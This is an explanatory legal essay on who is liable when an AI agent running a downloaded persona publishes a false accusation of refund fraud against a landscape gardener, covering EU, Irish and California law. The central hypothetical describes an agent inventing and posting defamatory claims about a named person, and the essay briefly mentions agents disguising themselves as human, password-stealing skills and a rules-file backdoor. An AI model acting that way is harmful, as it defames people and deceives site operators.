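Private certificates have no legal force of their own, so someone harmed by another person's agent has to rely on ordinary law, most of which predates AI agents. Suppose the garden-shop owner installs a free persona named Straight Talk from a registry. She lets her agent answer reviews and write the shop's blog without her checking each post. The persona calls for strong opinions and a refusal to back down, much as MJ Rathbun's did. A landscape gardener then writes in a review that half the shrubs he bought from the shop have died. The agent publishes a blog post that names him and falsely states that he fakes dead plants to get refunds. Two clients cancel, and he loses €6,000 of work.

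Five parties contributed to that post, and no court appears to have ruled on a case like it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) found in June that few US laws or judgments mention AI agents. The positions below are therefore estimates, first for a case where everyone is in Ireland, under EU law, and then for one where everyone is in California.

| Party | Part in the harm | Likely position | What no court has decided |
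|---|---|---|---|
| Installer (the shop) | Ran the agent and let it post unsupervised | Most exposed | How carefully an owner must check a stranger's file |
| Publisher | Wrote the persona | Little exposure unless it wanted or expected such attacks | Whether persona text can be a defective product |
| Registry | Hosted the file and gave it a Pass | Largely protected as a host | Whether a Pass creates a liability of its own |
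| Agent developer | Put the persona in the system prompt | Some exposure, mainly if it sells the program | Whether loading strangers' text so readily is a design defect |
| Model developer | Supplied the model that composed the words | Some exposure | Who legally provides the words an agent writes |

### The shop

The gardener would probably sue the shop first. The accusation appeared under the shop's name, and the owner had chosen the persona, connected the blog and decided not to review posts. Defamation law in the EU is mostly national, so an Irish court would apply Irish rules. In California, he would have to show that a false and damaging statement of fact about him reached other people. As a private person, he would also have to show that the shop was at least negligent.

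Letting an agent publish claims about named customers without reading them first is decent evidence of negligence. Failing to study the Straight Talk persona is weaker evidence, because nothing in it would lead a reader to expect an invented accusation.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 (California, 2025). The owner isn't automatically liable, since she can still dispute causation, argue that she could not have foreseen the post, and present evidence that others share the fault.

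MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes an earlier case in which Air Canada tried a similar defence. Its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. That decision concerned bad advice to a customer and doesn't bind courts in Ireland or California, but the owner would have trouble explaining why her agent should be treated differently.

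Other US states have taken different approaches. Texas's AI law, which took effect on the same day as California's, focuses on intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A Missouri bill would have made the deployer or user who directed an AI responsible for harm it caused, according to a summary by the Missouri House. Ungovr, a site that tracks state law, reports that the bill died when the legislature adjourned in May 2026.

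Contracts raise the same question of who is responsible for an agent's actions. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a program can form a binding contract if its action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. When plant-order buys the more expensive, peat-free compost, the supplier can point to the account and payment card that the owner gave her agent. She probably couldn't cancel the order just because the preference came from a stranger's file.

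Someone who installs a value specification for an agent cannot necessarily give that agent permission to use somebody else's site. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. A district court temporarily barred the agent from the site and rejected the argument that it inherited its users' permission. That order is on hold during an appeal. If the appeals court agrees with the district court, anyone who installs a file telling agents to pass as human could face legal trouble on every site that bans agents.

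### The publisher

Straight Talk contains no statement about the gardener, so its publisher did not defame him in the ordinary sense. He would have to argue that the publisher carelessly supplied text likely to make agents attack people.

US courts have been wary of such claims against authors. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the guide's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A persona file resembles both a book and software, because anyone can read it but its purpose is to steer a machine.

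The case would be different if the publisher had intended harm. A publisher who wrote "invent damaging facts about critics" could hardly claim not to have foreseen the result. Straight Talk is far from this, and from skills that steal passwords, whose publishers also risk prosecution. A presidential order of June 2026 directs the US Department of Justice to prioritise AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to obtain data unlawfully.

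Even with a good claim against the publisher, the gardener might recover little or nothing, because many publishers are anonymous or have no money.

### Product liability in the EU

The gardener might have a better claim under EU product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which expressly covers software, makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage from defective products even if they were careful, so the gardener would not have to prove negligence.

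The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording set the start one day later, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive, so a version of Straight Talk published in November 2026 may never come under the new rules, even if it causes damage in 2027.

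It is unsettled whether a persona file is software. The directive's preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", but it excludes information, such as the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software". A persona file is prose, like an e-book, but an agent program loads it and a model acts on it, which is at least similar to execution.

The directive makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, which control machinery such as 3D printers, and treats them as products. The gardener's lawyer could argue that a persona controls a machine in much the same way. The publisher's lawyer would answer that EU lawmakers limited the exception to files for making physical objects. The publisher seems to have the better argument on the text. A skill with scripts is much easier to classify as a product, because the scripts are programs.

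If a persona does count as software, the open-source exemption may still protect its author. The exemption covers only free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A free download isn't open source unless its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Under European Union law, a business can supply a product on the market even by giving it away. An enthusiast who published Straight Talk under an open licence would probably be exempt, but a consultancy that gave it away to attract clients probably would not. The publisher of money-radar, which was free but earned referral commissions, would have a weak claim to the exemption.

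The exemption does not cover a company that builds the file into an agent it sells, so that company can be liable for a defect in the file even though the author is not.

These rules probably make no practical difference to the gardener, because of the kind of harm he suffered. The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover damage to reputation, and pure economic loss, such as his €6,000, cannot trigger liability by itself. He might have a claim if the post caused a medically recognised psychological injury. He could then recover the income he lost because of that injury, but he would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court must presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and he shows that it is likely.

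Other harms fit the directive better. If a persona led the shop's agent to assure a customer that a poisonous berry was edible, the customer's injury would be among the harms the directive lists. The list also includes the loss of a customer's family photographs if they couldn't be recovered for free, but not the loss of the shop's own stock records, because the shop uses them for business.

### What a registry owes under EU law

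The Digital Services Act, which has applied to online services generally since February 2024, limits the liability of companies that host other people's material. A registry is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. It keeps this protection if it scans uploads voluntarily and in good faith. The Act covers services offered in the EU, so it can apply to an American registry with Irish users.

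Every host must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location and, in most cases, includes the sender's name and email address. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal content once it receives such a notice, if a careful host could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A host that removes or restricts content must give the uploader a statement of reasons.

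The gardener could use this procedure against the company that hosts the shop's blog, because the post defames him. It would not help him much against the registry, because "Don't stand down" is lawful advice, and a file does not become illegal content just because one agent behaved badly after reading it. A password-stealing skill is different, since its instructions serve an illegal purpose wherever somebody installs it.

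The rules on traders' identities are narrower, applying only to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders, such as a shop that sells personas for several publishers. These platforms must collect each trader's name, address, contact details, proof of identity and payment account details, make reasonable efforts to check them, and show buyers enough to identify the seller. Platforms run by small companies are generally exempt. A hobbyist who uploads a free file isn't a trader, so the rules don't cover most of the publishers in registries.

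A paid marketplace that learns a trader sold an illegal product must also notify consumers who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. No equivalent duty covers free skills, although they most need a recall system.

Marketplaces can be liable for defective products under the new Product Liability Directive if they meet two conditions. The marketplace must present the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace itself supplied it. It must also have failed to name a liable company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the injured person asking who was responsible. A free registry that clearly names each publisher is unlikely to meet these conditions.

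### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements" on the EU market, as the consultancy Thomas Murray summarises it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act defines software in terms of computer code, so a skill that contains a script can qualify, but a persona written entirely in prose probably doesn't.

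Duties also depend on each party's role and on whether it makes money from the software, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) explains. An unpaid publisher of a free skill will usually have no duties. Under the Act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market, and this exception should cover most of what ClawHub does.

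The Act gives lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy and cooperating with authorities, to open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support open-source software for commercial use over the long term. Whoever maintains an open-source agent program might be a steward. The European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 isn't binding, and according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it did not resolve an industry coalition's concerns about steward status.

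A company that sells an agent will also have to take care when using third-party components, including open-source ones. It must already send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. AIR disclosed the Plugin4Shell flaw six days after that reporting duty began, but a developer has to send the warning only if it knows of real attacks.

None of this would have helped the gardener. The Act is about security, and Straight Talk did not let an intruder into anything.

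### Section 230 and tools that filter

In California, the registry would rely on Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. That would probably defeat a claim against the registry for hosting Straight Talk. A claim over a Pass would be harder to defeat, because the registry wrote that assessment itself. But the gardener never relied on the Pass, so the shop owner would have more reason to complain about it.

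Section 230(c)(2) protects people who block material they find objectionable and people who supply the means to block it. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, had become responsible for users' posts by moderating them. Had the ruling stood, companies would have had a reason not to filter anything.

The leading case on suppliers of filters is the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed software that showed them adverts. Kaspersky's security program classified that software as malware and blocked it, allegedly even when users tried to let it through. The court held that Kaspersky was immune from liability because it had made available a technical means of restricting access to material it considered objectionable. The court also noted that customers who disliked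 Kaspersky's choices could buy another product.

The court also limited the rule to programs that filter, so word processors and video games get no immunity from this provision. Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried about abuse. He imagined a web browser that secretly removed search results critical of its maker, so users would never know they had a reason to switch.

The same court, the Ninth Circuit, considered a similar worry ten years later in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes sold competing security programs, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's software. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria, and its program began to block two of Enigma's most popular products as potentially unwanted. The judges held, two to one, that Section 230 does not protect blocking driven by anticompetitive motives.

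That ruling came at an early stage, when the court had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true. It did not find that Malwarebytes had acted unlawfully. Losing immunity only means that a defendant has to answer the claim.

These cases protect some kinds of value specifications better than others. A moderation policy that hides offers of invasive plants does what Section 230(c)(2) describes, but its author might have trouble qualifying for protection. Kaspersky counted as a provider of a computer service partly because it ran update servers, and someone who uploads one text file runs no server. The statute also protects a "user" of such a service, however, and a person who publishes through a registry is arguably using one. No court seems to have tested that argument for a policy file.

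The reasoning does not apply to Straight Talk, which led an agent to publish an accusation rather than restrict access to anything. It hardly applies to Plant-order either, since choosing one supplier's compost does not prevent anyone from seeing the others. It comes closer to applying when a purchasing skill removes suppliers from the list that the owner sees. If the publisher sells compost itself and the missing suppliers are its competitors, *Enigma* suggests that the publisher would have no immunity. If the skill also contains the publisher's referral links, the motive may be easier to prove than it was for antivirus software.

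### What a list's publisher pays

The longest court fight over a shared blocklist set little legal precedent. e360, an Illinois marketing company, sued Spamhaus, a British nonprofit, in 2006 for listing it as a spammer, alleging defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus first contested the case, then withdrew its defence. According to a passage quoted in Spam Resource's *7th Circuit Court Opinion on e360 v Spamhaus* (2007), Spamhaus's lawyer said it wished to "do absolutely nothing". The court entered a default judgment, which does not require a trial on whether the defendant did wrong, and awarded e360 $11,715,000.

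An appeals court let the default stand but cancelled the award because e360 had supported it with little more than its owner's sworn statement (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007). e360 then raised its estimate of the damage to $135 million, and reduced it to $122 million a week before trial. The trial judge awarded $27,002. The appeals court cut this to three dollars because e360 had measured lost revenue instead of lost profit (Seventh Circuit, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011).

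The court never decided whether a list's publisher is responsible for what subscribers do with it, and Section 230 played no part in the result. The judges did observe that Spamhaus only provided a list, which internet providers then used to block email, but they were explaining why Spamhaus's staff would not know how many of e360's messages had been blocked. The remark is therefore not a ruling that protects people who publish rules for other people's agents.

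A supplier harmed by a popular purchasing skill would have the same difficulty proving its losses. It would need to know how many agents followed the skill, how many orders it lost as a result, and how much profit those orders would have brought. Even so, a lawsuit could burden the publisher. Spamhaus spent five years in court before the award was reduced to three dollars, and a volunteer who ignored a foreign lawsuit could also end up with a default judgment.

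### The agent and model developers

The gardener could also argue that the agent program was badly designed because it accepted a stranger's text into the system prompt and allowed posting without approval. Its developer would answer that the owner chose the persona and the settings, and that the documentation had warned her that the program doesn't enforce instructions in a prompt. In California, the developer, like the owner, couldn't argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. If the program is free, a court may hesitate to hold its volunteer developers to a commercial manufacturer's duties.

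For the harms it covers, EU product law is somewhat stricter about unpredictability. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it supplies or agrees to, though making it possible to add a component does not count as agreement. The owner would therefore be responsible for a persona pasted in from a forum. The manufacturer would find it harder to deny responsibility for one installed by a built-in command from a registry it runs and reviews, though no court has yet ruled on this distinction.

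The model developer had less to do with the persona, but its model composed the accusation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, over a false claim that ChatGPT had made about him. The journalist who received the claim had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The gardener has a stronger case than Walters did, since the post about him was public, carried no warning and cost him clients.

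Section 230 may not protect the model developer the way it protects a host. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of that information, and a model that invents an accusation has done more than pass it on. But the shop, the persona and the review also shaped the post. Appeals courts do not appear to have settled how the rule applies to model-generated text.

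The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses one professionally. The shop is a deployer, and installing the Straight Talk persona doesn't change that, because an agent that answers reviews isn't high-risk under the Act. If the owner instead installed a "hiring manager" persona and had the agent filter job applications, she would change the system's intended purpose to one the Act generally treats as high-risk. She could then take on a provider's duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation, when the high-risk rules apply to her.

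The Act can also treat another third party as the provider if it makes such a change. It is unclear whether someone who publishes the hiring persona has made a change or only offered the means for one. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system normally need a written agreement with its provider, but those who publish tools under an open-source licence are exempt.

Editing a prompt is very unlikely to make someone the provider of the underlying model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when a modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and adding a persona file requires no training.

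### What public guidance asks for

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Its entry on supply chains covers prompts and tool definitions as well as code. OWASP mainly advises distributors to sign these components and record where they came from. It advises installers to accept only approved sources, pin exact versions by hash, run components in isolation and have a way to shut off a bad one everywhere. Other entries cover hijacked goals and poisoned memory. Because the list is about attacks, it gives little guidance on a persona that is openly combative or a skill that openly prefers one supplier.

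NIST, the US standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to work on security, identity and how agents operate together. Identity standards would let a website check which agent it is dealing with and who authorized it. They could help the gardener connect an anonymous post to the shop, but they wouldn't show who wrote the persona. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners have issued guidance on adopting agents. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, it recommends human oversight, logs, monitoring, clear accountability and no more access than the work requires.

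Public records of incidents do not yet help much in deciding which risks deserve rules. *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the attack as having already caused harm, although Pillar Security reported no victims. The entry's explanation is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD notes that it does not represent its official views.

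None of this guidance binds registries or installers by itself, but it can gain legal weight through a contract or statute that refers to it. MultiState notes that some state frameworks offer legal protection to companies that follow practices such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is otherwise voluntary. Courts can also treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful person would have done. For example, the gardener's lawyer could cite CISA's advice on human oversight and ask why nobody at the shop read a post that accused a customer of fraud.
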